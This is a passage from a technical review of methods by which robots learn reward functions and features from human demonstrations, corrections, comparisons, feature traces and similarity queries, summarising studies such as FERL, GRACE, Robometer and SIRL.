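The learned feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four written features already predicted best. The best trajectories for almost all drivers were nearly identical with the written features alone, but differed from driver to driver when the learned feature was added. With the learned feature, every driver's best trajectory except that same driver's stayed on the road without a collision.

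The network learned a feature that mixed several aspects of driving. For the first driver, its output was highest when the car drove straight and just to the left of the other car, and lower near the other car or off the road. For some drivers it favoured turning right, and a large weight on the written heading feature cancelled this out. As with the features d + t and d − t, this mixing causes problems only when someone reuses the feature with different weights.

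The choice of inputs also mattered. The network received the distance between the cars but not which one was ahead, so it could not learn a preference for either position. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, they found that the first driver preferred to be in front. Katz and colleagues suspect that a reward with only learned features might need too much data.

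### One network for three kinds of feedback

Mehta and Losey went further and removed the hand-written features. Their network maps a state directly to a reward between −1 and 1, and it learns from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together.

To learn features and weights together, these methods turn all feedback into comparisons. When the owner demonstrates a trajectory τ, the robot generates smooth random distortions τ′ of it and assumes that she prefers τ to each of them. Training then reduces the loss −log P(τ preferred to τ′), where P is the Bradley-Terry probability with β = 1.

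The robot learns from a correction that the corrected piece of trajectory should score higher than both the piece it replaced and distorted versions of itself. When the owner ranks trajectories, the robot uses her ranking directly. The total loss is the sum of the losses for all three kinds of feedback.

The distortions turn a single demonstration into many training examples, but they assume that every distorted path is worse than the original. If the owner moved the mug along the left side of the table for no particular reason, a path slightly to the right is just as good to her. The robot still counts it as worse and may learn to prefer the left side.

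The robot trains three such networks from different starting points and averages their rewards. It can also ask a person about two trajectories that some networks confidently rank one way and others the opposite way. In the simulation with 500 people, these questions led to better behaviour than random ones. An optimizer then finds the best trajectory under the averaged reward, so the robot doesn't need a long period of trial and error next to a person.

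Fifteen people tested Mehta and Losey's method on a real arm, five on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The same people also taught the arm with AIRL and with behaviour cloning, which copies actions without learning a reward (six demonstrations each), and with a method developed for Atari games (two demonstrations and four comparisons). The study measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the robot's. Mehta and Losey's method had significantly lower regret than AIRL and the Atari method on all three tasks, but significantly lower regret than behaviour cloning only when the task was keeping away from the person. Participants rated it the best learner, but did not clearly prefer it to behaviour cloning for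 future use.

The strongest result for joint learning comes from a simulation with ten artificial users and a real arm. It compared the network with two feature-based methods. One used a fixed set of features. The other, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, let the user teach each missing feature with ten feature traces, which are movements along which the feature's value steadily falls. All three methods then received one demonstration and 19 corrections. The network also received any feature the robot knew as an input. The table gives the network's final regret relative to the other two methods.

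| Features the robot knows | Stay close to the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No clear difference | Higher than taught features, no clear difference from fixed set | Higher than both |
| All but one | Lower than taught features, no clear difference from fixed set | Lower than both | Lower than both |
| None | Lower than both | Lower than both | Lower than both |

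The network did better than separately taught features, even though the traces were given in addition to the 20 inputs. But the tasks were simple, with one feature for the goal and one for how to reach it, and the simulated users knew the true reward. Regret was also measured only on the task the robot had just learned, so it may not reveal a spurious feature.

### Rewards written as code

When the reward is a neural network, it is hard to see which features it contains. Sapora and colleagues' method, GRACE, has a language model write the reward as a Python program instead. The language model receives some demonstrations and writes a set of programs that take a state and return a number. GRACE scores each program by how well it separates states in the demonstrations from states in negative examples, which are other trajectories, such as those of an agent that acts at random. Programs with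 higher scores are more likely to be sent back to the language model for rewriting, along with examples of states they scored wrongly. GRACE then keeps the best of the old and new programs. In some experiments, it also trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples, so that the search can correct errors the agent has exploited.

Useful pieces of code, such as a function that finds the agent's position, reappear in later programs. They work much like features, and a person can read them. The table shows how often agents succeeded at tasks in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with coloured objects and doors. GRACE used eight demonstrations per task, while GAIL used 2,000. The last column shows results for agents trained on the true reward.

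| Task | GRACE | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the matching door | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

GRACE and GAIL differed in their inputs as well as in the number of demonstrations. GRACE's programs read a grid that already lists the type and colour of every object, while GAIL's reward network worked from images. Much of the work of finding features was therefore done before GRACE started.

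The matching-door task also shows a pattern found in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Sapora and colleagues report that their learned rewards separated expert states from others perfectly on all the BabyAI tasks, yet on the matching-door task, agents trained with the learned reward succeeded less than half as often as agents trained with the true reward. A reward can rank the finished task above everything else and still give an agent little guidance toward it. In the two-door task, agents got stuck until the researchers asked the language model for a reward that rises steadily along the expert's path.

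GRACE does less well when states consist of many numbers. On a simulated humanoid running task, its agents averaged 5,809 or 5,921 points, depending on the language model, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to interpret long lists of numbers, and consider neural networks better suited to images.

### Reward models trained on a million trajectories

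Other researchers have tried to overcome the ambiguity with far more data. A robotic reward model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and scores how well the robot is doing. The same model is meant to work for many tasks and robots. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, count 114 such methods, including some that only query an existing vision-language model (a network trained on images and text).

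One of the strongest is Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe in *ROBOMETER*. They started from a vision-language model with four billion parameters and trained it on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. In successful demonstrations, the label for each frame is its position in the video, so a frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. This does not work for failures, in which a robot may get close to the goal and then drop the object. For these, the model learns from comparisons, which the researchers generate without human judges in three ways:

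- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task, and more progress beats less.
- A video that matches the instruction beats a video of a different task.
- A video played forwards beats one in which part of the action runs backwards.

They tested the model on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, with six kinds of robot or human hand, three of which were absent from the training data. The first measure below is the correlation between the score and elapsed time in successful videos. The second, Kendall's τ, shows how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

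| Training data | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation hardly changes, because a score that rises with time does well on it. The ranking improves greatly, which suggests that the comparisons and failures matter, not just the amount of data. RoboReward, an earlier model, reached at most 0.50 on the ranking measure.

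Training with Robometer's rewards raised a real arm's pretrained policy from 20% to 85% success on a task within 45 minutes, while the same training with RoboReward reached 55%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

In an independent test, Liang, Lin and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots by which parts of the task were complete at each moment, then ran 27 reward models and general-purpose language models on them. The test showed that such models still fail in some ways, but the best were good at judging whole attempts. They gave the most complete attempt the highest final score in at least three quarters of cases, whereas a random choice would have picked it in fewer than half.

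None of the models reliably detected when a robot lost progress. Robometer detected 26% of these losses, and only 18% of the losses it reported were real. It detected more than half of the cases in which a robot undid something it had already achieved. Losses caused by misplaced objects were particularly hard to detect, and no specialized model caught more than half of them. A robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf moves much like one that puts it on the right shelf, so a model has to check the destination against the instruction. This resembles the problem of spurious features with small data sets, because the robot's movements, the elapsed time and the real progress are correlated in most successful videos.

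### Learning from successful demonstrations only

To learn what bad behaviour looks like, Robometer needs examples of failure. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to do without them. It uses videos of people and robots performing tasks and treats them all as successful, although some of the robot videos have no label to confirm it.

The method uses an existing encoder to turn each image into a list of numbers. From the instruction and the recent images, a second network predicts how these numbers would change over the next half second if the task were going well. The reward depends on how closely the actual change u matches the predicted change v:

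direction = cos(u, v), size = exp(−|log(‖u‖ / ‖v‖)|)

reward = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

A perfect match gets a reward of 1. If the scene changes in the right direction but only half as much as predicted, the size term is 0.5 and the reward is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. A change of the right size in the opposite direction gets −1. A robot that drops an object close to the goal can therefore get a low reward even though the image still looks like a late stage of the task.

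Zhang and colleagues compared the average rewards their model gave to 234 successful and 166 failed attempts on a real robot. When each success was paired with each failure, the success had the higher reward in 95% of pairs, compared with 93% for Robometer. However, 200 of the successes were human demonstrations, while all the failures came from a robot policy. A score that ranked human demonstrations above the policy's attempts, and otherwise guessed, would also reach 93%. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well either model detects failure.

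The robot learning results are more informative. On four tabletop tasks with 50 trials each, a policy trained only to copy demonstrations succeeded in 17% of trials. It succeeded in 34.5% with guidance from Dream2Reward's rewards and in 28% with guidance from Robometer's. The improvement over copying is clear, but with 200 trials per method, the difference between the two reward models could easily be due to chance.

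### Does scale help with personal preferences?

Large training sets have made reward models much better at estimating a robot's progress on a written task, even with unfamiliar robots and rooms. The coffee robot's owner also cares about how it does the task. Suppose two trajectories both deliver her coffee, one over the laptop and one around it. Robometer isn't trained to prefer the second, because both count as complete and its training comparisons never rank one complete attempt at a task above another. Dream2Reward might even penalize the detour if most demonstrations in its data take the direct path.

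She could mention the laptop in the instruction. But if she has a preference that she cannot easily put into words, the model has to learn it from her feedback, and the tests of these models do not cover that. They measure success at the written task, so they treat two people who give the same instruction as wanting the same thing. In the closest experiment, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues continued Robometer's training on a new collection of about 11,000 successful and failed trajectories, far more than one owner could provide. This raised Kendall's τ from 0.44 to 0.80.

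The smaller studies come closer to her situation, but neither matches it fully. Katz and colleagues learned the real preferences of individual drivers, but they needed 100 answers from each driver and relied on four hand-written features. Mehta and Losey needed only six inputs per person and no hand-written features, but they told participants what to teach the robot.

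## Teaching the robot one feature at a time

Katz and colleagues' drivers each made 100 comparisons between whole trajectories, and the network had to learn the features from their answers. A person who already knows what bothers her can teach the robot more directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues proposed a method called FERL, in which she first teaches the robot each feature separately and then shows it how the features trade off. In the first version, the robot already had most of the features and learned a missing one. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to robots that start with no features.

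### Feature traces

Suppose the coffee robot has no feature for closeness to the laptop. Its owner teaches it one in five steps:

1. She places the arm so that the mug is directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest.
2. She moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance, while the robot records the states along the way. This movement is a feature trace.
3. She repeats this about ten times, in other directions and from other heights.
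4. The robot trains a neural network to give each state a number that falls along every trace.
5. The robot rescales the network's output to run from 0 to 1 and adds the network to its set of features.

She can teach other features in the same way. For tilt, she starts with an empty mug upside down and turns it upright. For closeness to a person, she starts with the arm right in front of him and moves it away. She moves it further in traces that go forwards than in those that go sideways, because people mind a robot in front of their face more than one beside them. Once the robot has all the features, it fits the weights using a few demonstrations or corrections from her. The robot can also ask for traces during a task if its current features cannot explain one of her corrections.

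A good demonstration never passes over the laptop, so the robot has to infer from the absence of such states that they are bad. A trace starts over the laptop, so it provides the kind of example that was missing from Tien and colleagues' feeding data, in which the spoon hardly ever went behind the person's head. A trace also lets the robot compare individual states, while a demonstration is evidence only about a trajectory's total reward.

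Bobu and colleagues rejected asking the owner to rate each state, because people cannot reliably put exact numbers on their preferences and the robot would need a great many ratings.

### Training the network

The robot turns the traces into pairs of states and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to them, with β = 1 and the feature φ in place of the reward. The result, P(s ≻ s′), is the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′. The first part of the training loss makes the feature fall along each trace:

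L_order = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′), summed over all pairs in which s comes before s′ on the same trace

If the network assigns 2 to a state above the laptop and 0 to a later state, P is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the values were swapped, the pair would add 2.13.

This part alone would let the feature fall from 5 to 4 on one trace and from 2 to 1 on another, even though both start above the laptop. The second part therefore pulls all the starting states towards one value and all the end states towards another:

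L_equal = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)], summed over all pairs of starts and all pairs of ends

A pair of starts with the values 2 and 0 adds 2.25 to this loss. A pair with equal values adds 1.39, the minimum. The robot minimizes L_order + λ L_equal, where λ sets the weight of the second term.

An average trace in the 2022 experiments had 31 states, which form 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650. The ten starts form 45 equivalence pairs and the ten ends form another 45, for a total of 90. Because 90 pairs would have little influence next to 4,650, Bobu and colleagues include each one five times and set λ to 10, which raises their total weight to 4,500.

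The data are less rich than these numbers make them look. The order of 31 states follows from the 30 pairs of neighbouring states, so the other 435 pairs on a trace add no information about the order. The pairs also come from only ten movements, and Bobu and colleagues note that giving the same trace ten times is no better than giving it once. The owner therefore has to vary the direction and height.

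Traces also don't determine the spacing of the feature's values. She may mind the first ten centimetres from the laptop much more than the next ten, but her trace looks the same either way. The spacing then depends on the network and on how the recorded states are spread along the trace. It affects the robot's behaviour later, when the feature is combined with others in a weighted sum.

By default, the method assumes that every trace runs from the highest value of the feature to the lowest. This is too strict for some features. If the owner dislikes the mug above the laptop or her phone, and minds it somewhat less in the gap between them, a trace that starts in the gap would mislead the robot. She can therefore add relative values, which are percentages for how strong the feature is at the start and end of a trace. If she rates the gap at 60%, the robot adds the missing 40% of the feature's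 range to that state's value before it compares the state with other starts. If a trace ends at 30% instead of 0%, the robot subtracts 30% of the range before it compares the end with other ends.

The resulting feature is still a neural network. It has 27 inputs, two layers of 64 units and about 6,000 adjustable parameters, and nothing in its design makes it depend on the laptop's position rather than the elbow's. FERL differs from joint learning in that its data bear more directly on the feature, but a network trained on traces can still learn something spurious.

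### Which features people could teach

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with seven joints. A person who knew the algorithm taught the arm six features: height above the table, tilt of the cup, closeness to the laptop, closeness to a laptop in a new position during the test, closeness to a person, and closeness to two objects or the gap between them. The teacher gave 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest. The researchers then compared each learned feature with a hand-written formula at 10,000 states across the arm's whole reach, many of them far from any trace.

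Four traces were enough for table height and for the laptop in a fixed place, while more complicated features needed more. With ten traces, the learned values closely resembled the formula for every feature except the one with two objects, where the network learned the general shape but not the details. The network's input was 27 numbers, the positions of all the joints and objects. When the researchers cut this to the nine numbers for the positions of the arm's hand and the two objects, the network learned the details too.

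The other 18 numbers had therefore made the results worse, by giving the network more ways to fit the traces. When the owner drags the mug away from the laptop, the elbow moves too, so a network can fit her trace by tracking the elbow. More inputs made the problem worse. Given all 97 numbers in a full description of the arm and objects, the network often learned spurious features. With 36 numbers (the 27 positions and nine for the orientation of the hand), it still did clearly worse on the person and on the laptop in a new place. The main experiments therefore used either positions or orientations, depending on the feature.

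This means someone had already told the robot whether the feature was about place or tilt. Bobu and colleagues tried to automate the choice by briefly training one network on each kind of input with half of the traces and keeping the one that fitted the other half better. This picked the right network in about 85% of experiments. In the rest, the robot learned a worse feature than it would have from all 36 numbers. They suggest the robot could instead ask the person a single question.

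The next experiment tested whether people who did not know the algorithm could teach features. Because of the pandemic, the 12 participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature, each gave ten traces for table height, the laptop and the person. Their features had far lower errors than untrained networks, and did not differ statistically significantly from features the researchers taught in the same simulator. With only 12 people, this is weak evidence that novices teach as well as experts, and Bobu and colleagues do not claim so. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found the mouse frustrating to use for giving them.

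All 12 participants had a technical background, and 11 were men, aged 18 to 30. The researchers told them which features to teach and showed them a picture of the correct one before the practice round. An owner who grabs the arm because something feels wrong has to work out for herself what the feature is. Even if she can name it, it may be too abstract to teach with traces. For example, if she wants people to feel comfortable around the robot as it moves, it isn't clear where she should place the arm to start a trace of discomfort. Features with sharp limits are also hard to teach this way, because a feature that jumps from bad to acceptable at one point doesn't fall steadily along any movement.

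### Do taught features lead to better rewards?

The researchers first tested robots that lacked one feature. The true reward was an equally weighted sum of two features, such as table height and closeness to the laptop. The robot already knew one of them and an irrelevant tilt feature. With FERL, it learned the missing feature from up to ten traces and the weights from corrections. With deep IRL, it learned the reward from up to ten demonstrations, which the researchers varied to make them as informative as possible. The deep IRL network also received the known features.

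FERL's reward was closer to the true one than deep IRL's with any amount of data. It improved with more traces, while deep IRL's reward did not improve with more demonstrations and depended heavily on which ones it received. For 100 new start and goal pairs, the trajectories planned with FERL's reward were also better on average. FERL's reward was still more accurate when the researchers replaced the expert's feature with those taught by the 12 novices, although deep IRL had an advantage in that comparison because it still learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

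The second test was harder because the robot began without any features. An expert taught it one, two or three features, then gave one demonstration for each.

| Features in the true reward | FERL received | Deep IRL received | Planned trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | Equally good |
| Table, laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | Better with FERL |
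| Table, laptop, person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | Better with FERL |

A trace is about half as long as a demonstration, so in the last row FERL learned from about 1,120 states and deep IRL from 1,920, though the expert made 33 separate movements for FERL and only 30 for deep IRL. Three demonstrations could be enough for FERL because the robot had only three weights left to find. Demonstrations have a weakness at this stage too, because they cannot show whether a person gave a feature little weight on purpose or just wasn't attending to it (*Robots That Know What to Ask*, 2026).

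The result depends on a favourable set-up. Every true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the expert had taught, so FERL started with the right structure, while deep IRL had to learn it. An owner also has to remember every feature that matters to her, and no experiment measured how often people forget one. The choice of comparison method matters too, since Mehta and Losey's network outperformed features taught with traces when the robot started with no features. In both cases, the developers of the better-performing method ran the comparison.

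When Bobu and colleagues built rewards from scratch out of features taught by the 12 novices, with expert demonstrations for the weights, they no longer found a reliable difference from deep IRL. They advise caution about this result because the novices had to teach with a mouse in a simulator, while deep IRL learned from an expert on the real arm. They expect better results from traces on a physical robot.

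The same handicap also applied in the test with one missing feature, but there the novices' features did help. In that test, the robot combined one noisy feature with others that were exactly right. A reward built from scratch has no exact features, so it includes the errors of every taught feature. That probably explains the difference, although the researchers did not test it separately. They propose that the robot show the person what it has learned, as a picture of the feature or as sample behaviour, so that she can reject a bad feature before it enters the reward.

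### Traces without a physical arm

To give a trace on a real robot, the owner has to start by putting the arm where she least wants it, which is risky if it is holding a full mug or a knife. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) let people give traces to a virtual arm that they see through a headset. The virtual arm can go anywhere without breaking anything. People can also turn each of its joints, whereas on many real arms they cannot push the elbow aside because the arm senses force only at the hand.

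They repeated Bobu and colleagues' experiments for the table, the laptop and the person on a different model of arm, with 20 traces per feature from the headset and 20 from the physical robot. The errors were similar for both sources. For the laptop, the headset did better on average because the program could display a translucent column above the laptop, which helped the demonstrator start in the right place. The study is a useful replication by a separate group, though it reuses the original code. The researchers gave all the traces themselves, so the study did not test whether untrained people do better with a headset than with a mouse.

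### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Suppose a cup sits right next to the laptop, and the owner does not mind the arm passing over the cup. Any trace that leads away from the laptop also leads away from the cup. In 2026, Ngui and colleagues tested this case with FERL's network and three new ones of their own. None of the four learned from the arm's movements that only the laptop mattered, and all gave high values to the whole area around both objects.

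Their method, FERRET, lets the owner edit the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion, with the same path, speed and posture, while she moves the laptop out of its way. The cup stays where it is, so only the laptop can account for the change. With these traces, one of the three new networks learned a feature close to the correct one.

That network receives each object's type and properties, such as whether it is open, fragile or hot, and the position of the arm's hand relative to the object. It does not receive the absolute positions of joints and objects. Moving the laptop ten centimetres to the left therefore changes the input in the same way as moving the hand ten centimetres to the right, so the network can learn from either. The network scores every object and combines the scores with a smooth version of the maximum.

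The other two networks learn the relations between objects on their own. They learned areas around the laptop that were too wide, but did better when the feature depended on an object's properties. In the test of such a feature, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers gave traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. The two networks had close to zero error for the closed cup. FERL's network has no input for the type of cup, so it learned the same feature for both.

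An owner could also separate laptop and cup with ordinary traces by moving the cup for some of them, but she would first have to notice that the two objects are easy to confuse. With FERRET, moving the object she cares about is already part of teaching. However, FERRET requires someone to list the objects' types and properties by hand, and the researchers again supplied all the traces. They have not yet studied how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene.

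### Features whose importance changes

The open cup is one case of a wider problem. Closeness to the laptop matters when the mug is full, hardly matters when it is empty, and may matter a little when it is half full. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the original feature and train a network to adjust it to the situation. The network takes the feature's value and the whole state, and returns a new value between 0 and 1:

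φ′ = f(φ(s), s)

To learn f, the robot shows the owner two states and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature. She might see an empty mug close to the laptop and a full mug at the same distance, and choose the first. If the robot respects the feature equally in both, she can say so, and the robot learns that the difference between the states doesn't affect that feature. The training loss has the same form as FERL's, with her choices in place of the ordered pairs and her ties in place of the equivalence pairs. The robot then fits ordinary weights over the adjusted features, using comparisons about the whole reward.

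The weights can then stay the same across situations. In the researchers' example, a person's preference for safety over speed does not change when the stove heats up, but the distance to the stove matters more for safety.

The researchers compared this with joint learning in three simulated tabletop scenes, each with three features and a state of 23 numbers. Joint learning trained one encoder on comparisons for 1, 10, 25 or 50 different rewards, with the same total number of questions. Both methods then learned ten new rewards. With only 5 to 10 comparisons per new reward, the adjusted features were up to 15% more accurate, and they reached the same accuracy as joint learning with a tenth as many comparisons.

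Some of this gap comes from the set-up. When only one feature depended on the situation, the method could use all 100 preparatory questions on it, and the researchers assumed the user would know which feature it was. The encoders for 25 and 50 rewards had only four and two questions per reward, respectively. The gap narrowed when all three features depended on the situation and each method had 300 preparatory questions. As in the tests of FERL, the true rewards were weighted sums of the kind of features the method learns.

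In the user study, participants taught the robot their own preferences, which addresses one objection to the FERL experiments. Twelve people aged 22 to 65 each answered 100 questions about how far a robot with a utensil should stay from a person, and 100 about its distance to a stove. They then rated features trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers, without knowing which was which. They rated all three above the unadjusted feature. Features trained on 50 answers rated higher than those trained on 25, but using all 100 improved the ratings only a little more. Because only the participants could say what the right answer was, the study measures how satisfied they were with a picture of the feature, not how a robot behaved.

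Their preferences differed considerably. For the distance to a person, six of the twelve followed one general pattern, and the other six described five variations on it, so a robot that came with the most common version would have suited only about half of them. The researchers still chose and named the features, and the method requires features that a person can understand.

The simulations also showed a weakness in asking about random pairs of states. The robot did not fully learn that distance to the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off, because too few questions covered that case. With a full cup, the adjusted laptop feature took the same low value almost everywhere. The researchers suggest collecting many examples within one important situation, and mention feature traces as a model.

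### From coordinates to camera data

The researchers gave FERL's networks the laptop's exact position. A robot in a kitchen has a depth camera, which produces a cloud of thousands of points, often with part of an object hidden. Ten traces are far too few to train a network on such input. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) use a simulator to address this problem. They teach the robot concepts, which are features that describe an object or the relation between two objects, such as whether a mug is upright or near a can.

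The person answers questions about simulated scenes, in which the computer knows the exact position, orientation and size of every object. A small network learns the concept from these few numbers. The simulator then generates 80,000 random scenes, and the small network labels each one. A larger network learns to predict the labels from simulated point clouds of the same scenes. Once deployed, the robot uses only the larger network, so it doesn't need the exact positions.

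Here the person gives labels instead of traces, and only has to say whether the concept applies. The researchers compared having the robot generate scenes and ask about them with having the person arrange objects to show good or bad examples. An experienced user needed two minutes to label 100 scenes and ten minutes to arrange 100. For most concepts, the robot learned more per example from arrangements, because two randomly placed objects are rarely aligned or one above the other. The robot could close much of this gap by asking about scenes where its current network's predictions were uncertain, and about slightly altered copies of the rarer kind of example.

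The robot also learned all nine concepts in the study faster when it asked about the concept itself. It asked whether the concept concerned a single object, whether the objects' absolute or relative positions mattered, and whether their sizes mattered, then dropped the irrelevant inputs. This is a more general form of the choice between positions and orientations in FERL.

After 500 labels, or about ten minutes of work, the larger network classified at least 80% of new scenes correctly for most of the nine concepts. A network that learned directly from point clouds with the same number of labels reached about 70% accuracy on the three concepts that depend only on where the objects are, such as "near" and "above". On the other six, which also depend on an object's shape and orientation, it did no better than chance.

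Classifying scenes with a concept is easier than acting on it. In a second test, the computer moved an object to wherever the learned concept was strongest, and the researchers checked whether the true concept applied there. For most concepts, it did in more than half of cases, but the network trained directly on point clouds succeeded in barely 10% of cases for several concepts. Tien and colleagues found a similar gap between test accuracy and behaviour.

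A program gave all the answers in these experiments. The method still worked when up to about 10% of the labels were randomly wrong but did much worse at 25%, and real people's mistakes may not be random. On a real arm with a depth camera, the learned concepts led to good placements for objects the robot had not seen. The method sometimes failed when much of an object was hidden, and because it ignored collisions, the robot sometimes made one object collide with another.

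## Learning a set of features from similarity judgements

An owner can teach a feature with traces only if she can name it and demonstrate it separately from other features, and she may not be able to do this for everything that matters to her. She might feel that two of the arm's trips with the coffee are much the same and a third is different, without being able to say how. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed learning the features from such judgements.

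In what Bobu, Liu and colleagues call a similarity query, the robot shows a person three trajectories and asks which two are most alike. Two trajectories should seem alike to her if they agree on all the features that matter, even if the arm moves quite differently, and should seem different if they disagree on any of those features. The robot can therefore learn from her answers what to keep and what to ignore, without anyone naming a feature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups similarity queries with feature traces because both teach the robot a representation instead of a reward.

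SIRL, which is short for similarity-based implicit representation learning, has four steps:

1. People answer a few hundred similarity queries about randomly chosen trajectories.
2. The robot trains an encoder that turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, its embedding, so that trajectories people consider alike have embeddings close together.
3. The robot freezes the encoder, so that later feedback can no longer change it.
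4. For each new person or task, the robot asks for comparisons and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward on top of the embedding.

The first three steps happen only once. The owner may want the mug far from the laptop on most days, but close to it to leave the table clear when the mug holds only an espresso. Both rewards depend on the same features, so she repeats only the fourth step. In the experiments, the reward was a small neural network on top of the embedding rather than a weighted sum.

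If the robot instead asked whether two trajectories are similar, yes or no, each person would have to set her own threshold for similarity. People are also better at relative judgements than absolute ones.

### Training on one answer

Suppose the owner picks trajectories P and Q as the most alike and leaves out N. The robot measures the distance between two trajectories as the squared distance between their embeddings, d(P, Q) = ‖φ(P) − φ(Q)‖², and computes a triplet loss:

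L = max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0)

The first term is zero only if P is closer to Q than to N by at least the margin α. The second is zero only if Q is closer to P than to N by the same margin. The usual triplet loss has only one term, with one item as the fixed reference. Here the owner chose P and Q as a pair, so each is the reference in one term. With only the first term, the robot could place P at 0, Q at 2 and N at 3 on a line, which meets the condition for P but leaves Q closer to N than to P.

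Say the encoder currently gives P the embedding (0.1, 0.2), Q (0.2, 0.2) and N (0.9, 0.7), and the margin is 1. The squared distances are 0.01 between P and Q, 0.89 between P and N, and 0.74 between Q and N. The first term is 0.01 − 0.89 + 1 = 0.12 and the second is 0.01 − 0.74 + 1 = 0.27, so the loss is 0.39.

The embeddings already match her answer, but the gap is smaller than the margin. If the robot could move the three points directly, a gradient step of size 0.01 would take P to (0.088, 0.19), Q to (0.182, 0.19) and N to (0.93, 0.72), and the loss would fall to about 0.19. Most of the improvement comes from the growing distance to N, since P and Q were already close together. Once N is far enough from both, the loss is zero and this answer has no further effect.

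In practice, the robot changes the encoder's parameters instead of moving the points directly. This also moves the embeddings of other trajectories, so the robot can learn about trajectories that nobody has judged.

### What the answers leave open

Similarity answers do not determine individual features. The coffee robot's features d (distance from the laptop) and t (how upright the mug is) give the same answer to every similarity query as the mixed features d + t and d − t. If two trips differ by Δd and Δt, their squared distance on the mixed features is (Δd + Δt)² + (Δd − Δt)² = 2(Δd² + Δt²). This is twice the squared distance on the original features for every pair of trips, so the closest pair stays the same. An owner who looks at one number in the embedding may therefore find a mixture that means nothing to her.

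Similarity judgements rule out some of the harmful representations that comparisons from one person allow. If the robot had shrunk the tilt feature a hundredfold, two trips that differed only in tilt would have nearly identical embeddings, and the judgements of a person who notices tilt would contradict this. *What Matters to You?* uses such judgements to define alignment, counting two representations as aligned if they agree on which trajectories are closer to each other than to a third.

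### Similarity queries against comparisons in simulation

Bobu, Liu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulated environments. GridRobot is a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. Each trajectory consists of nine positions and a final angle, or 19 input numbers. JacoRobot is the coffee scene, with 2,037 numbers per trajectory. Four features mattered in each environment. For the JacoRobot arm, they were height above the table, tilt, and the distances from the laptop and the person.

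A simulated person answered the similarity queries by computing the four features for each trajectory and picking the closest pair. The researchers compared SIRL with other ways to train an encoder, and varied the number of queries N from 100 to 1,000.

| Method | Data for training the encoder |
|---|---|
| SIRL | N similarity queries |
| Autoencoder | Trajectories without human answers, which the network learns to compress and rebuild |
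| One person | N comparisons from a simulated person who gives all features equal weight |
| Many people | N comparisons, divided among 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards |
| Random | None |

Multi-task preference pretraining learns from many people by giving each person a separate reward network. The networks share their first layers, which should come to contain features useful to everyone. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues later used this kind of joint learning as their comparison. Bobu, Peng and colleagues point out in their survey that this approach removes the need to list features but requires assembling enough different tasks.

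The first of the two measures, feature prediction error, shows whether the embedding contains the features. The researchers froze each encoder, fitted a linear map from its output to the four true features, and calculated the mean squared error of the map's predictions on new trajectories. Like the survey's alignment score, this measure does not penalize an embedding for mixing features, as in d + t and d − t.

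The second measure, test preference accuracy, shows whether the embedding helps the robot learn rewards. For each of 20 new rewards, the researchers trained a reward network on 10 to 190 comparisons and measured the share of new comparisons it predicted correctly. They did not have the robot plan motions with the learned rewards, and high accuracy does not guarantee good behaviour, as Tien and colleagues' experiments showed.

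SIRL had lower feature prediction error than every other method in the grid, and also on the arm once it had enough queries. With 1,000 queries, it led to the most accurate rewards in both environments. The autoencoder did about as well as the other baselines in the grid but much worse on the arm, where it had to reconstruct 2,037 closely related numbers, most of which the simulated person did not care about. Training SIRL's encoder as an autoencoder first helped in the grid but hurt on the arm with 1,000 queries.

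### Why a random start often did better

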